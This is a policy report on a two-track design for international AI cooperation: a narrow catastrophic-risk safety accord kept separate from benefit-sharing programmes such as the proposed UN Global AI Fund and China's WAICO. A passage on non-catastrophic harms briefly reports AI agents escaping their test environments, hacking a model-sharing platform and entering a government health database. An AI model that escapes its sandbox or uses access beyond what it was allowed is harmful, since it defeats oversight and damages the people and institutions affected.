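# Pairing a narrow AI safety accord with separate benefit-sharing programmes

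## What is a two-track design, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A two-track design is an arrangement for international cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) that keeps safety rules and development benefits in legally separate instruments. On one track, states negotiate a narrow safety accord, an international agreement that covers only catastrophic AI risks, such as humans losing control of an AI system or someone using one to kill on a mass scale. The other track consists of one or more benefit-sharing programmes, which aim to speed other countries' access to AI's gains through money, training, computing power or use of the models themselves. Negotiators on each track watch the other and may time their offers to it.

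No binding accord of this kind was in force in December 2026, though researchers have proposed several. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty that sets a threshold for compute, meaning the chips and computing capacity needed to train or run AI models. Developers who exceed it would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and governance. A network of AI safety institutes, most of them government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

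Other proposals are much broader. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a single convention for sharing AI's benefits, reducing its global risks and making legitimate decisions about its future. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) likewise pairs cross-border reporting on high-risk models with consultation platforms open to all states, following the precedent of the UN climate convention.

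### The trouble with narrow and with broad

Safety rules of this sort intrude heavily on a country's domestic affairs. Under the safety protocol that Cass-Beggs and colleagues sketch, a state might have to enforce international standards on its own developers and cooperate fully with monitoring of its AI facilities. A government can accept this more easily if it knows the rules cover only catastrophic risk. If the same agreement also covers taxes on AI profits or the price of model access, the government gives up control over far more and cannot easily tell what else it may have to give up.

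A country with no frontier developers has a different objection. If the leading developers show restraint, it becomes safer whether or not it signs, but signing brings duties and perhaps a limit on what its own firms may one day build. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, warns that states with less advanced AI sectors may evade international agreements, or stay out of them, if they fear for their domestic industry.

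Writing benefits into the accord would give such a country a reason to sign. But much of what was shared would have to come from the frontier states, chiefly the United States and China, which host the developers of the most advanced models. Dennis and colleagues cite American export controls on advanced chips, which Japan and the Netherlands help to enforce, and expect benefit-sharing to be most contentious when AI capabilities matter most strategically. That is probably also when the world would most need a safety accord. Sharing can also create a safety problem if it brings a lagging state close enough to the lead that it decides to race. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the leading states' own incentives when they enter an agreement may depend sensitively on the gap between them, which it assumes is about seven months in America's favour.

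Both demands came up at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give countries a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

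A two-track design meets the two demands in separate documents. Frontier states sign an accord with a short list of duties, and a fund, training scheme or compute pool outside the accord gives other countries a reason to join. This works only if the outside benefit affects those countries' decision to sign.

### Linkage with and without law

Issue linkage means settling two or more issues together so that a concession on one helps agreement on another. For example, a government might accept inspections of its data centres in the same talks where a frontier state promises it cloud computing credits.

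*Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* finds that states do better with a single "grand" agreement than with several when the issues are separable, because they can move spare enforcement power from one issue to another. For example, if a state would never risk losing a trade deal, the threat of losing it can also hold that state to an environmental bargain. The effect reverses when the issues are complements, meaning that success on one raises the value of success on the other. States also will not always want linkage. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2003) examines when states would vote for linkage before talks begin, and calls the answer "not trivial".

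Legal linkage means that binding text makes rights or duties on one issue depend on conduct on the other. For instance, a compute fund's charter might bar any country that refuses inspections under the safety accord. Political linkage rests on expectations, timing and donors' discretion instead of binding text. A donor might announce a training fund on the day the accord opens for signature and renew it each year for the countries that joined, even though neither document mentions the other.

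Conditionality is a rule or practice that makes a benefit depend on joining or complying with the accord, so it can be legal or political. For example, under one proposal that Scholefield and colleagues review, an international organisation would certify states that meet AI standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

*Conditionality, Separation, and Open Rules in Multilateral Institutions* (Conconi, 2001) compares conditionality with two other legal rules. Separation forbids states to use sanctions in one area to enforce cooperation in another, while open rules leave them free to do so. A two-track design has separate instruments but needs open rules, because it lets a donor choose whether to stop paying a country that leaves the accord. If the treaties imposed separation in Conconi's sense, a donor that cut off funds in response would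 be breaking them.

### How a mandate grows

Mission creep happens when the work of an agreement or body grows beyond the purposes its members first accepted. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a mild example. It began under a statute of 1956, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 expanded its mandate, but states negotiated that expansion openly. Growth can also come through a conference of the parties, the regular meeting where a treaty's members make decisions. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, describe such conferences as standing "legislative bodies". Members gain a seat in future negotiations but lose some freedom to choose whom they negotiate with on each issue.

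An accord that contains benefit duties from the start is broad, but its members have accepted that breadth, so it is not yet a case of mission creep. The worry is that its work will expand later. Dennis and colleagues list questions that any benefit-sharing scheme leaves open: whether every state should get an equal share or shares should follow population, whether the least developed states should receive more or receive it sooner, and which institutions should distribute the benefits inside a country with weak government. If the benefits are duties under the accord, its governing body has to answer all of these questions, and each answer creates new work that has little to do with catastrophic risk.

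### Help with compliance

A narrow accord can include implementation assistance, which is help that a country needs to carry out the accord itself, without this effect. Scholefield and colleagues report one such idea, regional AI safety institutes to support states that lack the expertise or resources for auditing.

Suppose the accord obliges each member to audit certain models, and one member has no auditors. Paying to train some helps that member meet a duty that every member has already accepted. The duty also limits how much help is needed, since the case for more money weakens once the country can do its audits. By contrast, a compute pool for farming applications may be an excellent use of money, but nothing in the accord requires it or defines how much is enough.

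Help with the accord's duties can be hard to separate from development benefits because the same people and equipment can serve both purposes. An auditor may leave for a start-up, and a cluster of chips bought for safety tests can also run commercial software. The accord's members can't tell from the chips alone which kind of help they are, so they would have to name the duty that each payment serves and size the payment to it. One organisation can still do both kinds of work. The IAEA, for example, carries out inspections and also runs technical cooperation projects in nuclear energy, which are development benefits.

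Implementation assistance is a limited incentive to join, because at best it covers the full cost of compliance and leaves the country no richer than if it had stayed outside. Advocates of wide participation therefore look to development benefits as well.

### What there is to share, and why anyone would share it

Dennis and colleagues sort benefit-sharing into three approaches, which follow AI's value chain from inputs to systems to profits:

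- **Resources.** These are the things developers need to build AI: compute, technical talent, data, and information about training methods. States could pool compute, much as a group of them pools resources for particle physics at the CERN laboratory, or subsidise cloud computing for developers in poorer countries.
- **Access to systems.** People use finished models through applications, through interfaces that connect a model to other software, or by downloading the models themselves.
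- **Financial proceeds.** Companies could promise in advance to donate profits above a very high threshold, governments could tax AI profits and raise foreign aid, or a public fund could buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends abroad.

Whether a donor can take a benefit back matters a good deal for linkage. A provider can reduce or withdraw cloud computing at any time, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Donors can stop future payments but usually have no control over money already paid. A donor keeps some influence over a country's conduct if it can withdraw the benefit. Otherwise, the benefit can reward little more than joining. Dennis and colleagues describe the risk for recipients, which is that a country might come to rely on foreign AI systems for its public services and then face a threat to cut them off.

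A benefit also gives little leverage if the country would get it anyway. The GovAI report considers whether markets will spread AI unaided, and its figures from early 2025 are mixed. Users in more than 150 countries had downloaded open models such as Meta's Llama 2, hundreds of millions of times in total. But moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface cost about $18 a month, roughly 9% of monthly GDP per head in India and 17% in Ethiopia, although prices were falling fast. About a third of the world's people had no reliable internet connection, so lower prices alone would not give them access.

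The report also distinguishes three kinds of motive behind calls for benefit-sharing. Some people want inclusive growth in low- and middle-income countries. Others want technological self-determination, meaning a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs. Frontier states may have geopolitical motives: to spread safety standards, reduce the pressure to race, strengthen collective security or win partners.

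Of these, the geopolitical motive gives a donor the clearest reason to connect a benefit with a safety accord. Dennis and colleagues compare such a bargain to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that promoted peaceful nuclear technology while trying to contain its dangers. A donor who mainly wants to reduce poverty has no obvious reason to exclude a poor country for staying outside the accord. An advocate of self-determination may see the requirement to join as a form of the dependence that benefit-sharing was supposed to reduce. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, think that "sharing" may mirror dependency, and that past efforts rarely corrected imbalances of power. They note that in global health, countries that give access to their genetic resources usually don't get the resulting benefits, such as pandemic products, in exchange.

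### Five designs

Negotiators can connect benefits to safety more or less tightly. The table runs from the tightest legal connection to none at all.

| Design | Who controls the benefit | What happens if it is not delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits as duties in the accord | All parties, through the accord's governing body | The supplier breaches the accord itself; depending on the text, recipients may suspend their safety duties |
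| Framework treaty with separate protocols | The parties to the benefit protocol, under a shared parent treaty | The supplier breaches the benefit protocol; the safety protocol still binds, but the quarrel reaches the shared conference of the parties |
| Separate instruments with formal conditionality | Donors or a fund's board, under written rules on who qualifies | Recipients have a claim only if the fund's rules give them one; their safety duties normally continue |
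| Separate instruments coordinated only politically | Each donor, at its own discretion | Recipients have no legal claim; they can protest, delay joining or cooperate less |
| Unconnected programmes | Each donor, for its own purposes | Recipients lose the benefit, and nobody expects the accord to suffer |

Making benefit-sharing a duty under the accord gives recipients the strongest claim to the benefits, but that claim can weaken the safety rules. Villalobos and Maas distinguish treaties that bind each party regardless of what the others do from treaties in which one party's performance depends on that of the others. If the accord is of the second kind, a late shipment of chips could become a lawful excuse for refusing an inspection. Drafters can avoid this by making the safety duties unconditional, but recipients then lose much of their leverage over the supplier.

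A framework treaty sets out general aims and leaves the details to protocols, which countries negotiate and sign separately. Cass-Beggs and colleagues list nine possible protocols, on subjects from access to AI tools to military use. They would put the one on catastrophic risk first, partly because safety may be somewhat easier to agree on than the other subjects. Villalobos and Maas add that most protocols are open only to parties to the parent treaty. Under that rule, a country would have to join the framework treaty to receive the benefits, but it could sign the benefit protocol without signing the safety one unless the text said otherwise.

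Formal conditionality closes that gap because a country must join the accord to qualify for the fund. But it legally links the two documents, so it is at most a borderline case of a two-track design. It also requires someone to rule on whether a country is complying, and that ruling decides who gets money. At the other end of the range, unconnected programmes resemble the patchwork that the Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls "multi-multilateral", in which different groups of states pursue different functions, including sharing AI's benefits.

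A two-track design, strictly defined, coordinates separate instruments politically. The accord's governing body has no benefits to allocate, and donors are free to respond when a country joins or leaves, but also free not to pay. Dennis and colleagues point out that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023, and they expect potential recipients to be sceptical of new promises. A country that plans around a benefit and then loses it may end up more vulnerable than if nobody had offered it. The case for a two-track design therefore depends on whether political linkage, backed only by expectations, can keep countries in the accord while limiting mission creep.

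## Whose participation does a narrow accord need, and what do those countries ask for?

A development fund outside the accord improves safety only if it attracts countries that the accord needs. Most countries could not build a frontier model today, so their signatures may matter less than advocates of wide membership think.

### The case that a few states are enough

The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to figures from the UN's scientific panel on AI cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). In a joint statement published by CIPESA (2026), an African digital-policy organisation, civil-society groups from the Global South estimate that US and Chinese companies control over 90% of AI data-centre capacity. The two figures measure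 different things, because an American company can own a data centre in another country, but by either measure the rest of the world has about a tenth.

Most leading developers are also American or Chinese. Chip production involves a few more countries. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and its most advanced factories depend on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. South Korean firms supply much of the memory.

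An agreement on limits among these few states could cover nearly all frontier training. A country without a large data centre would be promising not to do something it cannot do. Each extra member also brings its own demands and can delay agreement. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) notes that the United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents in September 2026. A bilateral deal like this does not need any other country's signature.

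This is a strong argument about the present. It also shows a limit of benefit-sharing, since the two states whose participation matters most do not need a development fund. But an accord would have to work for years, and in that time more countries may become able to build or misuse dangerous systems.

### Where more members would help

A country can accept binding membership in an accord, which brings duties such as admitting inspectors, or it can acquiesce. Acquiescence requires only that the country not obstruct the accord, although it may also choose to cooperate under its own laws.

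A narrow accord most clearly needs binding membership from countries that host large data centres. In May 2025, for example, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. American law can oblige an American company to report what it trains there, but foreign inspectors cannot enter the site without the Emirati government's permission. If a local company trains the model, American law may not apply at all. The host's consent has to be binding, but a bilateral treaty could secure it instead of the accord.

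A developer might also move abroad to escape the rules, much as shipowners register vessels in countries with light regulation. Some AI companies can move quickly. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. A frontier developer would find it harder, because it would need a very large number of advanced chips in its new country and the accord's members could refuse to export them. The accord therefore needs a possible haven to join only if that country has enough chips of its own or can buy them from a supplier outside the accord.

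Enforcing an accord through the chip supply chain requires firm commitments from suppliers, since one willing seller could undo everyone else's controls. Countries that chips only pass through can help without joining. For example, Malaysia, acting under its own law, announced in July 2025 that exporters of American AI chips would need a permit. Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing technology supply chains, is based on a nonbinding declaration. Tanner and colleagues report that it had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit and that the State Department plans to fund a platform that records where chips come from and speeds them through customs, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports. The platform is meant for secure trade rather than AI safety, but its records could help enforce an accord.

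Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could make almost any country relevant to the accord. The best time to act is before release, when the accord needs only the developer's home state. After release, someone could use the model to plan an attack from anywhere, so there is a case for laws against misuse in every country. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed narrow agreements that all countries can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

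Countries that sign such a ban may not enforce it. *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (Richardson, 2026), an attendee's account of the meeting, reports the view that many African countries sign treaties but don't implement them at home. Helping those countries implement the ban would probably do more for safety than getting their signatures.

Other countries' votes matter if the accord relies on UN bodies. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the members of its scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations. Supporters of a UN body need other governments to vote for it or abstain, but those governments don't have to accept any safety duties.

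A small benefit might be enough to win some countries' votes. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the resources poorer countries need to take a meaningful part in the next UN dialogue on AI.

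Finally, wider participation can make an accord more legitimate. The South Centre, an intergovernmental policy organisation of developing countries, argues in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that discussions will be legitimate only if the Global South has an equal voice. An equal voice requires a real say in the rules, but a country could have that without taking on the same duties as a frontier state. Legitimacy also affects enforcement, because a government that sees the accord as a way for rich countries to protect their lead has little reason to help them catch chip smugglers.

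For now, the accord has to bind the frontier states, the chip suppliers and the hosts of large data centres, while most other countries need only cooperate or not obstruct it. A training fund for the least developed countries might win votes and goodwill, but it would do little to persuade a Gulf state or a middle-income country that wants advanced chips. If dangerous models become cheaper to train, the accord will have to bind more countries, some of which may be poor.

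### Making it costly to stay out

Countries may also join because they would lose something by staying out. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea, proposing an international AI organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions rather than individual companies. The organisation would check whether each state's regulation of civilian AI met agreed minimum standards and whether the state enforced them.

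Certified states could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and stop exports of specialised chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions. The standards could make these trade controls a condition of certification, so a state would have to apply them to keep its access to certified markets.

The cost of staying out therefore rises as others join. Suppose a country exports $10 billion of AI-dependent goods each year, of which $3 billion goes to certified states. If its biggest customer, which buys another $4 billion, becomes certified, the country has $7 billion at risk instead of $3 billion, even though its exports haven't changed.

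Trager and colleagues draw on the international bodies for civil aviation, shipping and efforts against money laundering. The last of these, the Financial Action Task Force, lists countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere treat business with those countries as riskier. A similar scheme for AI would not depend on foreign aid budgets, and its penalties would most affect countries that trade heavily in AI products or want many chips, which are largely the countries the accord has to bind.

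The scheme would work less well on poor countries. Some have so few AI-dependent exports that an import ban would hardly affect them. Others might want to comply but fail certification because they have no trained regulators, so the scheme would still need implementation assistance. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether a product had involved an uncertified AI system, particularly for software.

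The scheme also depends on whether the United States and China join at the start. Without the United States, the certified states would lack the largest source of frontier models and chip designs. If China stayed out, it could supply countries that had lost access elsewhere. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the choice many governments already face between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese models. Countries that can use the Chinese models have less to fear from losing access to the American ones.

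Conditions of this kind have attracted some political interest. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), President Emmanuel Macron of France argued in November 2026 that market access should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, a declaration that 18 heads of state and government had signed. But writing such a condition into trade rules is legal linkage, which a two-track design is meant to avoid.

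### What the United States and China say about UN-led governance

The American government rejects global governance of AI, though not all international cooperation on it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said so at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and warned against "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). President Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports.

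Other officials have been more open to coordination. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said in June that the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but was discussing coordination on cybersecurity, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. He added that it had not yet decided how to proceed, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026).

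Kratsios told the Security Council in September that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. This concern about expanding scope suggests that a short, fixed list of duties would be easier for the United States to accept than a broad convention. But binding duties and inspections would still go far beyond the coordination that Helberg described.

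China wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. At the Geneva meeting in July, its ambassador, Jia Guide, also called for a focus on capacity-building and said countries should be free to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva*, 2026). In an earlier list of principles, the ministry asked for a greater voice for developing countries and opposed "the overstretching of the national security concept". China could easily use that last principle to object to export controls on chips, including controls meant to enforce an accord.

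China's support for the UN fits well with what many developing countries want, but it doesn't commit China to inspections of its own developers. Other governments, like the United States, have resisted particular UN texts. The European Union, Japan, Switzerland and Norway also opposed the Russian draft in November, and Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.

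In principle, separate tracks could suit both frontier states. They could negotiate safety duties in a small group outside the UN, while China and developing countries pursued capacity-building inside it. But developing countries have asked for a say in safety rules as well as for help with AI.

### What governments asked for in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Secretary-General Guterres later said that 111 of those countries, about two thirds, had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, allAfrica reports. He presumably meant dedicated international forums, since every UN member could take part in the General Assembly's AI resolutions of 2024.

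*The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) describes the United States as outside the event or peripheral to it. "Peripheral" is more accurate, because Tanner and colleagues report that a White House adviser attended and spoke about adoption and economic growth.

Organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Tanner and colleagues do not divide the governments by income, so the ranking is only indirect evidence of what poorer countries want. The statements made in Geneva are more direct evidence. The Group of 77 (2026), a coalition of developing countries that spoke jointly with China, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue", and the South Centre used almost the same words.

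The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, listed four areas of emerging agreement in their summary on the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page: AI's promise for development, the divides in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. None is specifically about catastrophic risk. Some leaders did raise it, and Richardson reports warnings that companies were moving towards AI that improves itself with less human control. But a narrow safety accord would address only a small part of what most delegations had come to discuss.

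Neither the Group of 77 nor the South Centre offered to accept safety duties in exchange for benefits. The Group of 77 said that principles such as human oversight must come with concrete support so that all countries can implement them. A narrow accord could include this implementation assistance, but their other requests go well beyond it.

### What a fund could provide

Money is the simplest request to meet. The South Centre wants more financing for AI infrastructure, including through a proposed Global Fund on AI. The Group of 77 asked for "innovative voluntary financing options", which would fit a separate programme better than a duty in the accord. But a small scholarship fund would not satisfy the group, which wants support to extend beyond isolated training courses to universities, research centres and regulators, and wants to close gaps in energy and computing capacity.

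Technology is harder for a fund to provide. A fund can pay for cloud computing, but it can't make a company reveal its training methods or a government approve an export licence. The South Centre wants states to mandate knowledge-sharing and technology transfer, so purely voluntary programmes wouldn't meet its request. It also wants states to promote open-source AI. If the accord restricted the release of dangerous open-weight models, countries might give up something they had asked for and could reasonably want compensation.

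Aneja and Gupta criticise the assumption that greater access to AI is inherently good, and ask who profits as a "brittle and risky technology" spreads. They also want enforceable rules for frontier companies and governments, which a fund cannot provide.

Another request, for a say in the rules, can be met only partly with money. A fund could pay for travel and technical advisers, and Zambia's abstention suggests that this would be welcome. But it could not fix the high rate of visa refusals that, according to Richardson, keeps African experts out of international meetings, and it would not give anyone a vote. The South Centre wants developing countries to help set safety approaches and evaluation frameworks, so the accord would have to give them a role in its own decisions.

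The South Centre asks for "interoperability, not uniformity" in regulation, because it wants each country to keep room for its own policies. An accord that covered only catastrophic risks would help with this, since it would leave countries free to set their own rules on data, employment and most uses of AI.

Many of the harms that countries want protection from are not catastrophic. The Center on International Cooperation describes two incidents from 2026. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Australia's prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics. Countries may also face everyday risks from models that perform worse, and can be less safe, in African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to a brief by the UN's scientific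 panel. A fund could pay for countries to test models in their own languages, but testing would not settle who pays for the harm a model causes.

In answer to a question at the Bridgetown summit, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said an AI company should have to pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. She also said her government should be able to cut off a company's models in an emergency. A hacked bank would normally fall outside an accord on catastrophic risks, so Barbados would have to seek that protection through national law, contracts with AI companies or a separate agreement on liability, or else press for a broader accord.

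## What AI benefit-sharing programmes exist, and are any tied to safety commitments?

Several programmes offer, or plan to offer, the money, training and technology that governments asked for in Geneva. None publicly requires a country to limit dangerous AI, admit inspectors or join a safety accord. Some include safety among their aims, and others set different conditions, such as reaching development milestones or being a "trusted partner" of the United States.

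Most of the sums organisers mention are targets (amounts they hope to raise) rather than pledges (amounts donors have promised) or disbursements (amounts recipients have received). A government deciding whether to join an accord would be unwise to count money that no donor has promised, and a donor can threaten to stop payments only after they have started.

### What the General Assembly agreed

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both by consensus. The United States led the first, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (resolution 78/265). SC Magazine describes it as non-binding and counts more than 120 co-sponsors. China proposed the second, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (resolution 78/311). It had over 140 co-sponsors, according to China Daily's *UNGA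 adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024).

Each numbered paragraph of an Assembly resolution opens with a verb that shows how much the Assembly is asking. In both texts, the first numbered paragraph opens with "Resolves to bridge", referring to the AI divide and other digital divides. This states a shared intent but sets no sum or deadline and names no payer.

In resolution 78/265, the Assembly "calls upon" member states to "provide assistance to developing countries", including by "aiming to increase funding" for research. In resolution 78/311, it "encourages" developed countries, and developing countries "in a position to do so", to increase training, technical help and technology transfer. These are requests, so a state that gives nothing breaks no duty. Both resolutions also say that technology transfer should be "on mutually agreed terms", so a company can refuse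 if it dislikes the terms. The South Centre has requested mandatory transfer, which goes well beyond either resolution.

The firmest verb in resolution 78/311 is in its last paragraph, where the General Assembly "Requests" the Secretary-General to report on the difficulties that developing countries face. This is in effect an instruction, since he works for the UN, but he had to carry it out "within existing resources", so even this task came with no new money.

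The safety passages are no firmer. In 78/265, the Assembly "Encourages" states, "where appropriate", to promote measures such as testing AI systems for risks before deployment. In its strongest wording, it "calls upon" them to "refrain from or cease" using systems that cannot comply with human rights law. Both resolutions leave out military AI, and neither makes help conditional on safety measures. A country that ignored every safety passage could still ask for training, though it would have no right to receive it.

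Developing countries can still cite the resolutions when they ask donors for help, and each frontier state has backed one. That support may not last. The United States voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel on AI less than two years after leading resolution 78/265.

UN members addressed funding a little more directly in the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared aims for digital technology adopted in September 2024. The Compact is an annex to another Assembly resolution, so it is no more binding than the other two texts. In it, governments asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks this request, lists the submission of his report as the only milestone and marks it as completed, so the UN can treat the request as fulfilled whether or not anyone finances the options.

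### The proposed Global Fund

In September 2024, a UN advisory body recommended a global AI fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". UN Secretary-General António Guterres developed a version of the idea in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), the report the Compact had requested.

The report sorts countries into five tiers, from tier 0, where they have little computing power, usable data or expertise, to tier 4, where they can train their own large models. The fund would begin with tiers 0 and 1, because private investors rarely lend to countries in those tiers. With an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, it would help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years. A typical tier 1 country has a national AI strategy, some computing equipment in a university or ministry, and a few pilot projects in fields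 such as health.

Each country would receive little if many shared the money. The UN classes 92 states as least developed, landlocked developing or small island developing countries. Split equally among them, $3 billion would give each about $33 million, and $1 billion about $11 million.

Independent experts would assess each proposal, and a steering committee of donors, UN bodies and representatives of recipients would then guide decisions. Some grants would depend on results, as they do at the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. A country would receive further payments once it reached agreed milestones.

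The plan therefore already ties grants to milestones, but these would measure AI capacity rather than safety. The committee could easily add a safety milestone, such as having a trained team that can test models for dangerous capabilities. If an accord required such tests, the grant would in effect help recipients implement it. Requiring recipients to join the accord would be harder to reconcile with the report, which says that grants should respond to demand and respect national ownership.

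Raising the money is the main difficulty. One option in the report is for large technology platforms to donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. At the higher rate, raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of those transactions. The report cites the airline ticket charge that supports Unitaid, a global health agency, and has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006. At that pace, roughly $130 million a year, an AI fund would need more than 20 years to reach $3 billion. Governments impose the ticket charge by law, whereas a technology company could stop donating at any time.

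Another option is to copy the bonds that finance Gavi, the vaccine alliance. Donors make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sells bonds against those pledges, and Gavi receives the proceeds immediately. The bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. Funding AI benefits this way would make them more credible to recipients. But if a country left the safety accord, only the fund's own committee could cut it off. Donors could not cancel their pledges, since the money would already be owed to bondholders.

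In February 2026 Guterres set the fund a target of $3 billion, which he called "less than one per cent" of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to Global Issues' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). In July he was still promising to present recommendations for it soon, Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reports. According to the latest reports as of December 2026, the fund is still a proposal and has paid out nothing. The Bridgetown summit in November proposed regional pools of AI chips and called in general terms for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua.

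The UN already has a much smaller fund, the Digital Cooperation Fund. Donors had committed $8.6 million to it by March 2026, according to the fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). The $3 billion target is about 350 times as large. The fund pays for work on AI governance, open-source software and public digital systems, and is raising money to bring delegates from developing countries to the UN's AI dialogue. This is close to what Zambia wanted when it abstained in November, and it would cost very little compared with data centres.

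In his report, Guterres mentions a $60 billion fund that a 2025 summit on AI in Africa resolved to establish, but warns that several recent announcements did not make clear where the money would come from. Even if the African fund covered all 54 countries on the continent, it would leave out 48 vulnerable states elsewhere.

### China's new organisation and its training offers

China has moved faster than the UN to set up an institution. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body outside the UN. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as 10 African and 12 Asian countries (TNW, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran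 and Tanzania, signed two weeks later (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026), bringing the total to 37.

China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) summarises WAICO's founding agreement. The organisation is to be independent, follow the purposes of the UN Charter and uphold "extensive consultation, joint contribution, and shared benefits". It aims to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable direction". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI technologies and services as another objective.

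Safety is one of WAICO's purposes, but China Daily's summary mentions no budget and no duty to audit models, limit training or admit inspectors. A member could support all of WAICO's aims without changing how it regulates AI companies.

China itself has promised more specific benefits. At the conference that followed the signing, President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, Caixin Global (2026) reports. China also plans AI application centres with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and will provide its Mazu weather-warning system to 30 countries. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, gives the same number of training places.

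Outsiders can check the pledge of 5,000 training places because it has a number and a deadline. But the pledge is small, since dividing the places equally among the Group of 77's 134 members would give each seven or eight a year. Most of the training has yet to take place, and the pledge has no published cash value. Caixin describes the offer as being for developing countries in general, so a government may not have to join WAICO to benefit.

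Some members will want more than training. Caixin reported that Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, told the conference that developing countries needed broader access to advanced models and computing power.

WAICO already closely resembles the benefit-sharing half of a two-track design, because it is a separate body with its own treaty and members. But China has not publicly suggested that WAICO members should join a safety accord.

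### Programmes that rely on investors and buyers

The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative in Nairobi in February 2026. Its headline figure is far larger than that of China's training offer. The initiative is a partnership rather than a treaty organisation, and it aims to bring together investment in AI for African economies.

The two organisations plan to analyse each country's opportunities, get projects ready for financing, and introduce them to governments and investors. They will start with five countries and expand to twenty by the end of 2027, according to UNDP (2026).

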